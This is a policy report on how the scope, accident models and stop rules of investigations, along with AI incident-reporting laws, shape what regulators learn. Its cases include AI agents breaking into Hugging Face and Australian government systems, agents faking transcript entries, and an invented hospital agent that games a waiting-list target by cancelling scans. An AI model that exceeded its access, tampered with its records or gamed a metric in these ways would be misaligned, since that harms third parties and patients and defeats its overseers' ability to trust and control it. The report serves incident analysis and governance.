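# How the scope of incident investigations determines what AI governance can learn from them

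## What an incident investigation is and what sets its scope

After an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, an investigation can establish what happened and why, but only within limits that somebody has set. Those limits determine what the people who govern AI can learn. On 26 August 2026, the AI developer OpenAI published a technical report on how AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, came out the same day. OpenAI could trace the trouble back to May and explain why its safeguards had failed, which METR and Redwood's remit did not cover. METR and Redwood could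 show how the agents' reasoning looked to researchers whom OpenAI did not pay, which no company can do for itself.

An incident investigation establishes what happened in an event, or a linked series of events, and why. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system or other technology caused harm, contributed to it, or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies considerably. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents but distinguishes both from hazards, which are conditions in a system that have not yet led to any event. Aviation law reserves "incident" for occurrences less serious than an accident, and AI statutes use still other definitions.

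Aviation law also has a good working description of an investigation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) says that a safety investigation includes gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions, determining causes or contributing factors and, where appropriate, making recommendations. Causes may be "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof", and identifying one does not imply that anyone was at fault. The breadth of that wording matters because an omission leaves no wreckage, so investigators have to look for it and need permission to do so. The same is true of many contributing factors, which are conditions without which the event would have been less likely or less harmful. The scope of an investigation is the set of questions, dates, systems, people and evidence it may examine.

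Several other activities produce documents that look like the findings of an investigation. An incident report that a company files with an authority mainly announces the event. California, for example, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Few organisations will understand a complicated failure within these deadlines. An incident database gathers reports of many events. The best-known ones for AI rely on press coverage and public submissions, so they can show which kinds of harm recur, but their editors cannot question a company's engineers or inspect its logs. Wei and Heim conclude that these databases often lack the information needed for safety learning.

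An audit does not need an event at all. The auditor compares an organisation's practice with a standard, and an organisation can pass an audit in the month before a disaster. A pre-release evaluation also looks forward: the developer sets a model tasks in order to measure what it can do before the public gets access to it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such tests cover the failures somebody anticipated, whereas real use can produce others. (The Hugging Face intrusion began during capability testing, so an evaluation can itself become the event under investigation.)

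A trial, like an investigation, starts from an event, but the court decides only whether a defendant is liable or guilty. It can leave aside evidence that bears on neither, however instructive. British law separates inquiries from trials. A panel under the *Inquiries Act 2005* has no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, although it need not withhold a finding merely because readers may infer liability from it. The separation is less clear in practice. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 research works, and several of the scholars it cites argue that an inquiry cannot avoid establishing blame once it names individuals who contributed to an event.

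### Agents and the records they leave

Most of this vocabulary is older than AI. The evidence is newer, and it needs some explanation.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A developer turns one into an agent by connecting it to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it operate a computer. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. This loop can run for many steps without anyone watching. Developers often run many copies of one model at once, each a separate agent with its own task.

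A transcript is the record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's actions and, if the developer has kept it, the agent's chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they act. Investigators in other fields have little comparable evidence. A cockpit recorder preserves what pilots said aloud, but a chain of thought can include reasoning about whether the next step is allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a sentence from one agent's notes in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face: "This is arguably unauthorized".

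An agent's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its next action, so an investigator who finds no sign of a motive there has not ruled it out. Agents can also tamper with the record. METR found faked entries, all of them small tests, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A single transcript can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so nobody can read a thousand of them. Investigators have to sample the transcripts or let other AI systems do most of the reading.

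### Four purposes and the questions they call for

People order investigations for different reasons, and the reason determines which questions are worth asking. An inquiry may be meant to prevent a repeat, assign blame, compensate victims or give the public an account of what happened. The Political Quarterly summarises a scheme by Sir Ian Kennedy, who chaired the inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. He distinguished a forensic purpose (establishing the facts), a social one (holding people to account and helping those affected to heal) and a remedial one (recommending changes). Goodwin and colleagues add a political function, since ordering an inquiry gives an impression of decisive action. For this report, Kennedy's social purpose is better split into accountability and healing, because each requires an investigator to ask different questions.

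Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses an AI agent to manage scan appointments, with a target of shortening the waiting list. Over one weekend the agent cancels sixty follow-up scans, because a patient whose appointment is cancelled no longer counts as waiting. The staff discover this four months later. By then two patients have advanced cancers that the scans would have shown at an earlier stage.

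An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat will ask why the agent could cancel an appointment without a person's approval, why the target rewarded cancellation, why nobody noticed for four months, and whether other hospitals use the same product with the same settings. Most of the answers will be conditions, some of which will come from the developer or whoever devised the target.

Someone who wants to assign blame will ask who approved the agent's permissions, what that person knew about the risk and whether the decision fell below a professional standard. If a manager followed the supplier's written advice, the inquiry clears the manager and either turns to the supplier or ends. Because a badly designed target is not an offence, the inquiry leaves the waiting-list target unchanged.

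An investigation meant to settle compensation needs different facts: which patients lost their scans, how much of each patient's illness the delay caused, and who must pay. It relies mainly on medical evidence and uses the agent's transcript only to help settle whose failure it was. Finally, an inquiry meant to give the public an account has to find out when the hospital learned of the cancellations, what it told the patients, and whether anyone had raised the alarm before. It also has to explain its findings in words the patients' families can follow.

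All four inquiries would start from the same list of sixty cancelled scans, but a reader could not work out one inquiry's findings from another's report. A single investigation could in principle cover all the questions, but the purposes interfere with each other. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and note that systems meant for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine do not volunteer information, and although Wei and Heim studied reporting rather than investigation, a witness in an investigation faces much the same incentive.

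Under European aviation law, the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents. British public inquiries usually have several purposes. *The Value of Public Inquiries, Ethical Accountability, and Patient Voices* notes that some, including the Infected Blood Inquiry, also recommend financial redress. In *Public inquiries*, a study for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) argue that inquiries often begin without a clear, shared understanding of their core purpose, and that ministers promise more than an inquiry can deliver. The aviation model seems the better guide for anyone who mainly wants AI systems to become safer, but it requires some other body to deal with victims' claims and any wrongdoing.

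### Who investigates

An accident board is a permanent public body that investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame. Each EU member state must have one for civil aviation. The board must be independent of the authorities that certify aircraft and license crews, because their decisions may be among the causes of an accident.

An investigation is internal if the organisation under examination commissions it, even if hired outsiders carry it out. According to *Humanizing harm*, international policy usually directs health care providers to investigate harmful events this way. Outside investigators neither work for the organisation nor take its money, but they may need its invitation, as METR and Redwood did.

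A public inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up for one event or scandal, most often led by a serving or retired senior judge, and it usually reports in public. McKee and colleagues counted 27 under way across the United Kingdom in December 2025, the highest number on record.

### The five choices that set the scope

Many factors constrain an incident investigation, even though those in charge often promise to examine everything, according to a paper from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. Five choices account for much of the constraint, and in an internal investigation one organisation makes all five.

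Somebody has to decide which event to examine, and where that event begins and ends. For most civil aircraft in the European Union, the law settles which events to examine by requiring an investigation of every accident and serious incident. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many. Goodwin and colleagues describe research by Boudes and Laroche, who showed that a seemingly objective chronology already suggests a storyline, and that a different starting point may change how the same events are understood. The hospital's investigation will be about an agent if it starts on the weekend of the cancellations, but it may turn out to be about procurement if it starts when the hospital bought the software.

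The commissioner is the person or body that orders an investigation, appoints the investigators and sets their terms. Under the Inquiries Act, a government minister does all of this, after consulting the chair about the terms, even when the inquiry is into the government's own conduct. An accident board doesn't need a commissioner for each new accident. The European boards have a standing duty to investigate, and the law forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone.

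The commissioner's main instrument is the terms of reference, a written statement of the questions an investigation must answer and the limits it must keep to. In a British statutory inquiry, they specify the matters at issue, any particular facts the panel must determine, whether it should make recommendations, and anything else the minister wants to specify about scope. The panel can use its powers only within those terms, so a chair who finds an important cause outside them has to persuade the minister to change them. A European accident board determines the extent of its own investigation, based on the accident's consequences and the lessons it expects to draw. Its investigators can therefore decide where to look next as they learn about the accident, though this freedom has limits, as the recitals to *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* also mention the cost-efficient use of investigators'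 time and money.

Wide terms of reference are of little use without evidence. The chair of a statutory inquiry can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents, while a non-statutory inquiry depends on their cooperation. In an AI case, the developer's computers are likely to hold much of what an investigator needs. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical material (what users asked for, what the agent did and how its permissions changed) from organisational material, which includes records of design decisions, risk registers and the path by which a warning should have reached somebody with the authority to act. An investigator who obtains only transcripts can explain in detail what an agent did but can say much less about why nobody stopped it.

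The last choice is who controls publication. An organisation that admits outside investigators may keep the right to remove passages from their report, for instance to protect trade secrets, and readers cannot take these removals into account unless they know about them. Some reports therefore include a redaction statement, which explains what was removed, who removed it and whether the removal mattered to the conclusions. In the redaction statement on the cover page of its August 2026 report, METR stated that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

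## How the questions asked limit the causes found

Even with wide terms of reference and good evidence, an investigator reports only a few of an accident's causes. An accident has many contributing causes, and each of those has causes of its own. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) points out that an investigator can follow any answer with another "why", so the list of causes is in theory infinite. Which causes the investigator reports depends heavily on their accident model, meaning their assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. It also depends on their stop rule, the stated or unstated rule for when to stop asking what caused a cause.

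In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) concluded that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind, because every method biases the search.

### One failure under three accident models

In the invented hospital example, an AI agent cancelled sixty follow-up scans over a weekend to shorten the waiting list. Suppose the investigators want only to prevent a repeat and nobody withholds evidence from them. They learn a few more facts. On the Friday, a manager had told the agent to bring the list below 400 patients by Monday. Staff were once supposed to approve every change the agent made, but it made several hundred a day, and the hospital switched the approval step off in the spring. A weekly list of cancellations went to the mailbox of a clerk who had left. The regional health authority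 paid the hospital a bonus for a short waiting list.

The oldest accident model is a linear chain of events. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, trace it to Heinrich, who in 1931 described industrial accidents as chains that start from a mechanical or, most often, human root cause. An investigator using this model works backwards from the two late diagnoses. The cancers grew because the patients missed their scans, which the agent had cancelled because that was the quickest way to carry out the Friday instruction. The investigator concludes that the root cause was a careless instruction and recommends a rule that forbids the agent to cancel follow-up scans. The hospital can add the rule in an afternoon. It would prevent this failure, but the agent could still relabel the same patients as "routine reviews", if those do not count as waiting either.

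In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason proposed a model of layered defences, known as the Swiss cheese model. It likens each defence to a slice of cheese with holes, and harm gets through where the holes line up. With this model, the investigator asks why each defence let the cancellations pass, and looks for weaknesses that existed long before the weekend. Nobody had to approve a cancellation, and nobody read the weekly list. The letters to patients mentioned only a "change" to their appointment, so few rang to ask. The hospital can restore approval for cancellations alone, which are few enough for staff to check properly, send the list to someone who still works there, and rewrite the letter. These repairs would also catch a human clerk's mistaken cancellations. However, the agent would still be working towards a target that it can meet by removing patients from the list.

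Whole-system models drop the assumption that some part must have failed. One of them, STAMP, which Nancy Leveson published in 2004, treats safety as a matter of control. People keep a process within safe limits by acting on feedback about it, and the investigator asks why their control was ineffective. At the hospital, the manager watched the length of the waiting list, saw it fall and concluded that the agent was doing well. The supplier collected the same figure from its customers and adjusted the product to improve it, and the health authority based the bonus on that figure. All of them acted sensibly on a number that falls whether a patient leaves the list after a scan or without ever getting one. On this account, the accident happened because the measure was flawed and because radiologists had no way to raise worries with the people who set the target. The fix is to count patients as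 waiting until they have had the scan or a doctor has decided that they no longer need it. The hospital cannot make that change alone, because the health authority defines the measure.

All three explanations are true and rest on the same evidence, but each calls for different people to act. If every hospital investigated such failures as chains of events, a national regulator could read a hundred reports and learn only that the managers involved should word their instructions better.

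The whole-system model is not always the right choice, because it takes longer and its conclusions are harder to check. Anyone can verify that the approval step was off, but the claim that a different bonus would have prevented the harm is a judgement. Qureshi, in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, argues that traditional models are inadequate for accidents in modern systems that do not result from the failure of a single component. Hollnagel and Speziali are more cautious, having started from 21 methods and found none that suits all conditions. In the preface to their survey, the regulator notes that simpler methods suit most incidents in the nuclear industry, and suggests asking, among other things, whether something similar has happened before, whether the event stayed within one part of the system, and whether the consequences were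 out of proportion to what set them off. A chain model is probably enough for an agent that deletes the wrong file for the tenth time. The hospital case was new and involved several organisations, and one instruction led to two advanced cancers, so a whole-system analysis seems justified. Investigators may not have a suitable method, since Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that methods typically lag behind changes in technology and organisations by 20 years or more.

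### What manuals tell investigators to look for

Few investigators choose an accident model for each case. Many follow a manual, and every manual contains a model, even if it is not stated. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel published a comparison of eight accident investigation manuals. They examined each manual's accident model, meaning its assumptions about how different factors interact to cause or prevent accidents. They also recorded the kinds of factor an investigator should consider, which they called the scope (a narrower use of the word than in this report), and the activities that made up an investigation.

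All eight manuals used what Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel call complex linear models. In such a model several factors can combine, as in the Swiss cheese model, but an investigator can still trace the outcome back to them step by step. The manuals covered a broad range of factors, generally including people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers summed up the consequence as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", meaning that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model. They added a second principle, "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix", because the causes typically became specific problems to repair.

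The 2009 study, in a passage that Cedergren and Petersen quote, says that the model and the range of factors should be kept apart because each affects the outcome separately. A manual that lists "organisation" among its factors would prompt the hospital's investigators to record the unread mailbox, but it would not necessarily lead them to the waiting-list figure, which caused harm only because of how three organisations used it. Adding permitted topics is therefore not enough if the investigators still expect to find a fault in each one.

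Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) also report, in *Olycksutredning och sedan* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then what?"), that the manuals gave investigators strong support for analysing an event and writing the report, but weaker and more uneven support for devising, introducing and following up remedies.

Investigators may depart from a manual, and Cedergren and Petersen examined what they published. They took 35 railway reports that the accident boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009, picked out every sentence in the analysis that described a cause, and sorted these into three levels. The lowest level covered equipment and staff actions, the next covered company management, and the highest covered regulators, associations and government. The boards put considerable emphasis on the lowest level and much less on the other two. Cedergren and Petersen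 also interviewed two people from each board and found that investigators tended to concentrate on their own areas of expertise.

The counts alone cannot prove a bias, since nobody has an independent record of the true causes. A report may focus on a wheel because the wheel broke. The interviews make the bias more plausible. If it carries over to AI, a team of machine-learning engineers will be quickest to find causes inside the model.

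Wrigstad and colleagues were able to check whether several investigations of the same event correct each other, in the case of a death in a Swedish university hospital in October 2010. A patient was recovering from heart-valve surgery in an intensive care unit that was running short of beds, so doctors moved her for the night to a cardiology unit, where a nurse later found her lifeless. The hospital investigated for 4 months, the health care regulator for 24 and the national accident board for 33. Their reports ran to 14, 18 and 81 pages, respectively.

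The hospital and the accident board each named four causes. All eight came from the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death, and several were nearly identical, such as the poor handover between staff and the lack of a routine for patients lodged in another unit. The regulator, whose job was to review the hospital's investigation, kept to the hospital's account of the causes. None of the three named a cause outside the hospital, although the regulator's own report described bed shortages as a recurring problem in thoracic surgery. The accident board noted a 366-page monitor manual and 17 reports of other events involving cardiac monitoring in the same unit, but it did not examine how nurses and monitors worked together. Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the agreement to a shared assumption that an accident is a departure from a safe way of working and that closer control of staff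 will prevent the next one.

The case suggests that neither independence nor a larger budget is enough by itself to widen the range of causes an investigation finds. But it involves only one death, and the three accounts were not fully independent, because in Sweden the authorities that investigate later always use the hospital's own investigation as a main source. The hospital and the accident board had also set themselves the same three questions: what happened, why, and how to avoid a recurrence.

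### Where investigators stop

The idea of the stop rule comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991), he argued that anyone who identifies the causes of an accident afterwards relies on a pragmatic rule for when to end the analysis, and that this has theoretical, ethical and legal implications. For example, the person or organization at which the analysis stops tends to look responsible.

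Cedergren and Petersen list three stop rules from Rasmussen's earlier work. Investigators stop when missing information prevents them from following the causal path any further. In the hospital case, this would happen if the supplier had deleted the agent's written reasoning after thirty days. They also stop when they reach something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation. "The manager gave a careless instruction" would qualify, because careless managers are familiar. And they stop when a cure is available. Once someone proposes a rule against cancelling scans, investigators no longer feel pressure to ask why cancelling was attractive.

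For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators at length. Six worked in health care, four in road traffic, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the workplace safety authority. The study examined what pushes investigators towards or away from the ideal of finding the causes first and then fixing them. It found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a currently practical remedy could be found, so the available remedies helped determine which causes investigators identified.

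The interviews also showed why causes that investigators had found could go unfixed. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that the choice of remedies depended partly on which causes mattered most and partly on how easy it was to find a concrete proposal. Investigators also met resistance from organisations that objected to the cost or did not think safety very important. Most of these obstacles were more like the organisational conditions behind accidents than errors of reasoning.

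Twenty-two interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and all the interviewees worked in one country. But a questionnaire study of 108 Swedish investigators, *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010), is consistent with the interviews. The respondents considered staffing for investigations rather scarce, and they disagreed about how far the "human factor" was a dominant cause of accidents. In *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) report that even advanced methods in very safe organisations, such as air traffic control providers, are subject to the pressures of everyday work.

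The hospital can reasonably stop at a practical remedy, since it cannot change the health authority's bonus scheme and has patients to protect this week. But others could have used the rest of the analysis, including the health authority, which could change the bonus but will read a report that ends with a rule for one agent.

### What a report's silence is worth

People who govern AI also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. If the hospital publishes a report with nothing about the supplier's testing, a regulator may take this as a sign that the testing was sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the inquiry was to find and publish a problem if there was one.

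Let p be the probability, before anyone reads the report, that the supplier's testing was seriously deficient. Let d be the probability that the inquiry would have found and published the deficiency if it existed. Silence can then arise in two ways. Either the testing was deficient and the inquiry missed the fact or kept it back, which has probability p(1 − d), or the testing was sound, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. After silence, the probability that the testing was deficient is therefore:

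p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 0.30, so that 30 in every 100 suppliers test deficiently. If d is 0.8, inquiries expose 24 of the 30 and miss 6. The other 76 reports don't mention deficient testing, but 6 of them, or about 8%, concern deficient suppliers. If d is 0.4, the figure is 18 out of 88, or about 20%. If d is 0, none of the 100 reports mentions deficient testing, and reading one leaves the probability that its supplier is deficient at 30%.

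An inquiry reports a problem only if four steps succeed. The question must fall within scope, the evidence must reach the investigators, their method must turn that evidence into a finding, and whoever controls publication must release it. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, gives d. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, d is about 0.52, so the inquiry would miss nearly half of such problems even though each step is likely to succeed. The probability that a problem exists when the inquiry reports none is then about 17%. Perfect access to evidence would raise d to about 0.65 and lower the 17% to 13%.

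Skilled researchers and good transcripts can't make up for a question that an investigation's scope excludes. METR and Redwood's remit for the Hugging Face incident did not cover why OpenAI's safeguards had failed, so if their report doesn't address that question, this is not evidence that the safeguards were well designed.

All these numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that inquiries never report a deficiency where there is none, and that a report's wording contains no hints of deficiencies it doesn't mention. If a report says that the supplier "was unable to provide" its test records, for example, a careful reader will raise the probability of a deficiency.

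The result for d = 0 also requires that the question was left out for reasons unrelated to the answer. A commissioner who suspects a problem may exclude it on purpose. If commissioners exclude the supplier's testing half the time when it was deficient, but only a tenth of the time when it was sound, then an exclusion raises the chance that the testing was deficient from 30% (the same p as before) to 68%.

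### Whether a stated limit does less harm

Every inquiry needs limits, because investigators are scarce, they can always ask "why?" again, and a report can't protect anyone until it is finished. More time also does not reliably lead investigators to look more widely. The Swedish accident board took more than eight times as long as the hospital, but the causes it found all fell within the same six hours.

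The calculation partly supports the common reply that a limit does less damage when the investigators state and justify it. Suppose that the supplier's testing was out of scope but the investigators don't mention this in their report. A regulator who assumes the inquiry was thorough, with d at 0.8, will put the chance of deficient testing at 8% when it should still be 30%. One sentence about the exclusion would prevent that error. It wouldn't uncover the deficiency, but the regulator would know that someone else still has to examine the testing.

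The justification also helps with the other danger, that the commissioner left the question out because of the likely answer. Outsiders can check a reason such as "another authority is already examining the supplier's tests". If the commissioner says only that the question is "outside the remit", they have nothing to check and would be right to remain suspicious.

The reply works less well for accident models, because investigators can only declare the limits they know about. Cedergren and Petersen observe that investigators often adopt assumptions implicitly, from their own understanding of accidents or from their method. The three Swedish teams probably would not have written that they had assumed from the start that accidents are departures from the rules. Hollnagel and Speziali ask investigators to acknowledge both the explicit and implicit assumptions in their methods. At a minimum,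 investigators could name their method and say where they stopped and why. If the hospital's investigators said they had followed each cause only as far as a measure the hospital could take itself, a reader at the health authority would know that they had not examined the bonus.

Being open about an investigation's scope does not ensure that people learn from it, because whoever commissions the investigation could openly exclude every awkward question, give a plausible reason for each exclusion, and publish an honest report from which nobody learns much.

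## Which events are investigated

All of this applies only to events that somebody investigates. In the calculation above, an event that nobody investigates has a d of 0 for every question, and it produces no report whose omissions could be interpreted. The choice of which events to investigate can also skew a whole body of reports in a way that no single report reveals. If investigators examine only events that hurt people, a regulator can read every report carefully and still not learn how often agents overstep their limits without hurting anyone.

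European aviation boards have little choice about which events to investigate, because their duty covers serious incidents, in which an accident very nearly happened, as well as accidents. No accident board for AI has a comparable duty. A few laws require AI developers to report certain events to an authority. Officials can hardly investigate an event they haven't heard of, so the reporting criteria limit which events they can select. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires a company that reports a serious incident to investigate it, which makes the investigation internal by default. California's law requires little more than a short description of the event.

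### What the laws count as an incident

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, 2 days to notify the authorities of a critical infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 for most other cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that every category requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

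California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, three require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues found no other trigger in the two laws that currently works without confirmed harm.

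New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied the term to much larger harms: death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. New York requires reports within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one.

Only California's law was fully in operation at the start of December 2026. It took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has moved to postpone to December 2027 and August 2028. A US House committee approved a bill in September 2024 that would have had the federal standards institute study voluntary reporting of AI incidents. The bill would not have required developers to report, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

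A hypothetical case shows what these definitions cover. A developer gives an agent a research question, and the agent gets past an access block on another organisation's server. It copies some internal files that contain no personal information, leaves a small file behind and returns to its task.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers some events before harm? | Arguably, some breaches of fundamental-rights law | Yes, deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |
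| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In operation in December 2026? | Postponement under way | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Must the developer report the test case? | Probably not | Only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way described | Same as California |

Nobody in this case has suffered a harm listed in the EU AI Act. If the files had contained personal data, the Act's clause on fundamental rights might apply, but Gomez and colleagues note that a company would first have to work out which obligations the clause covers and what counts as breaching each one. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it may not cover an agent in a training run at all.

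In California, the developer has arguably lost control of the agent, but that counts only if someone dies or is injured. Whether the break-in must be reported therefore depends on the deception clause. The developer might have to report it if the agent hid it from the developer's monitoring, but not if every step was visible in the agent's transcript. This makes some sense if the law is mainly aimed at models that their developers can no longer supervise, but it is of little help to the organisation that owns the server.

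Both states' rules exclude almost all near misses. A failed attempt at the same break-in would not be reportable in either state unless the agent had also deceived its developer. Some rules in other fields require reports earlier. Gomez and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues include a similar trigger in their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The framework escalates any case in which a developer loses control of a model, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and it has a separate criterion for near misses.

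The framework's designers applied it to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no action, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the designers classed as a near miss. This was a desk exercise, and they chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the results are better evidence of why real reporting rules fail than of how often they do.

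One reason is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. When people used the AI model Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, it produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the millions together would reach four or five. The EU's rules require financial firms to add together computer failures that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

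Other harms are ongoing and have no clear start time to count from. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating this as a permanent incident would make the trigger for investigation meaningless, but ignoring it would overlook a serious risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track fraud losses and raise an alarm when these exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate or severity of a harm would trigger an investigation. This seems sensible, but it needs a baseline, and companies don't currently measure these harms in the same way.

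### What press reports leave out

Where the law doesn't require a report, researchers depend largely on public databases, which use broader definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm event", so it could include the test case. AIAAIC's repository of AI incidents and controversies covers events that could cause harm, but only once they have become public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors reputable media for its own collection, and its definition requires actual harm. A broad definition makes little difference if only the developer knows about the event.

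The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur in a year. Of these, 100 visibly harm someone outside the company, and the other 900 leave traces only in a developer's logs. If journalists report half of the first group and 1% of the second, a database built on their work will have 59 entries. Only 9 of them (about 15%) will concern events without visible harm, although such events make up 90% of all incidents. Now suppose that one developer searches its logs and publishes another 90 of these events. The database grows to 149 entries although the number of incidents has not changed, and that developer appears to have the worst record because it searched more thoroughly than the others.

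These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. The direction of the bias is much clearer, because a journalist usually needs a victim, a leak or a visible malfunction to start from. Journalists sometimes report an incident before the company discloses it, as Reuters did with one involving OpenAI and a wiki. Databases can therefore include some events that a developer has not disclosed, and would be worth keeping even if every developer had a duty to report.

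Developers don't detect every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### The Medicare breach

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 closely resembles the test case. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to a timeline based on official documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance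 scheme. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.) The model retrieved public and non-public data and, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), also wrote files to an internal server.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia appears to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it later, when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

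Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. At 2.42am on 10 September, its security team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The team reported a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used, and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. By 15 September they had confirmed the vulnerability and informed the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

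A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the breach had already gone undiscovered for 54 days, and OpenAI found it only because it searched its old runs. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot make a company search for breaches, and a badly designed one might discourage it from searching. The European and Californian definitions would probably not have covered the breach anyway.

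The search found that the agent had accessed three other government systems in June, and OpenAI later notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such cases. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) reported similar activity at US federal agencies. OpenAI has put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Its competitor Anthropic told the Australian parliament that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That is useful to Australia, but it doesn't show whether a search would find unauthorised interactions with other organisations' systems.

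Several bodies then looked into the breach. OpenAI examined its agent's runs, while Services Australia tested the portal and closed the gap. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) announced a "rapid review", which it would lead with security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself. The government also formed a taskforce and, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), told departments to check their outdated computer systems. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and set up its own Australian taskforce.

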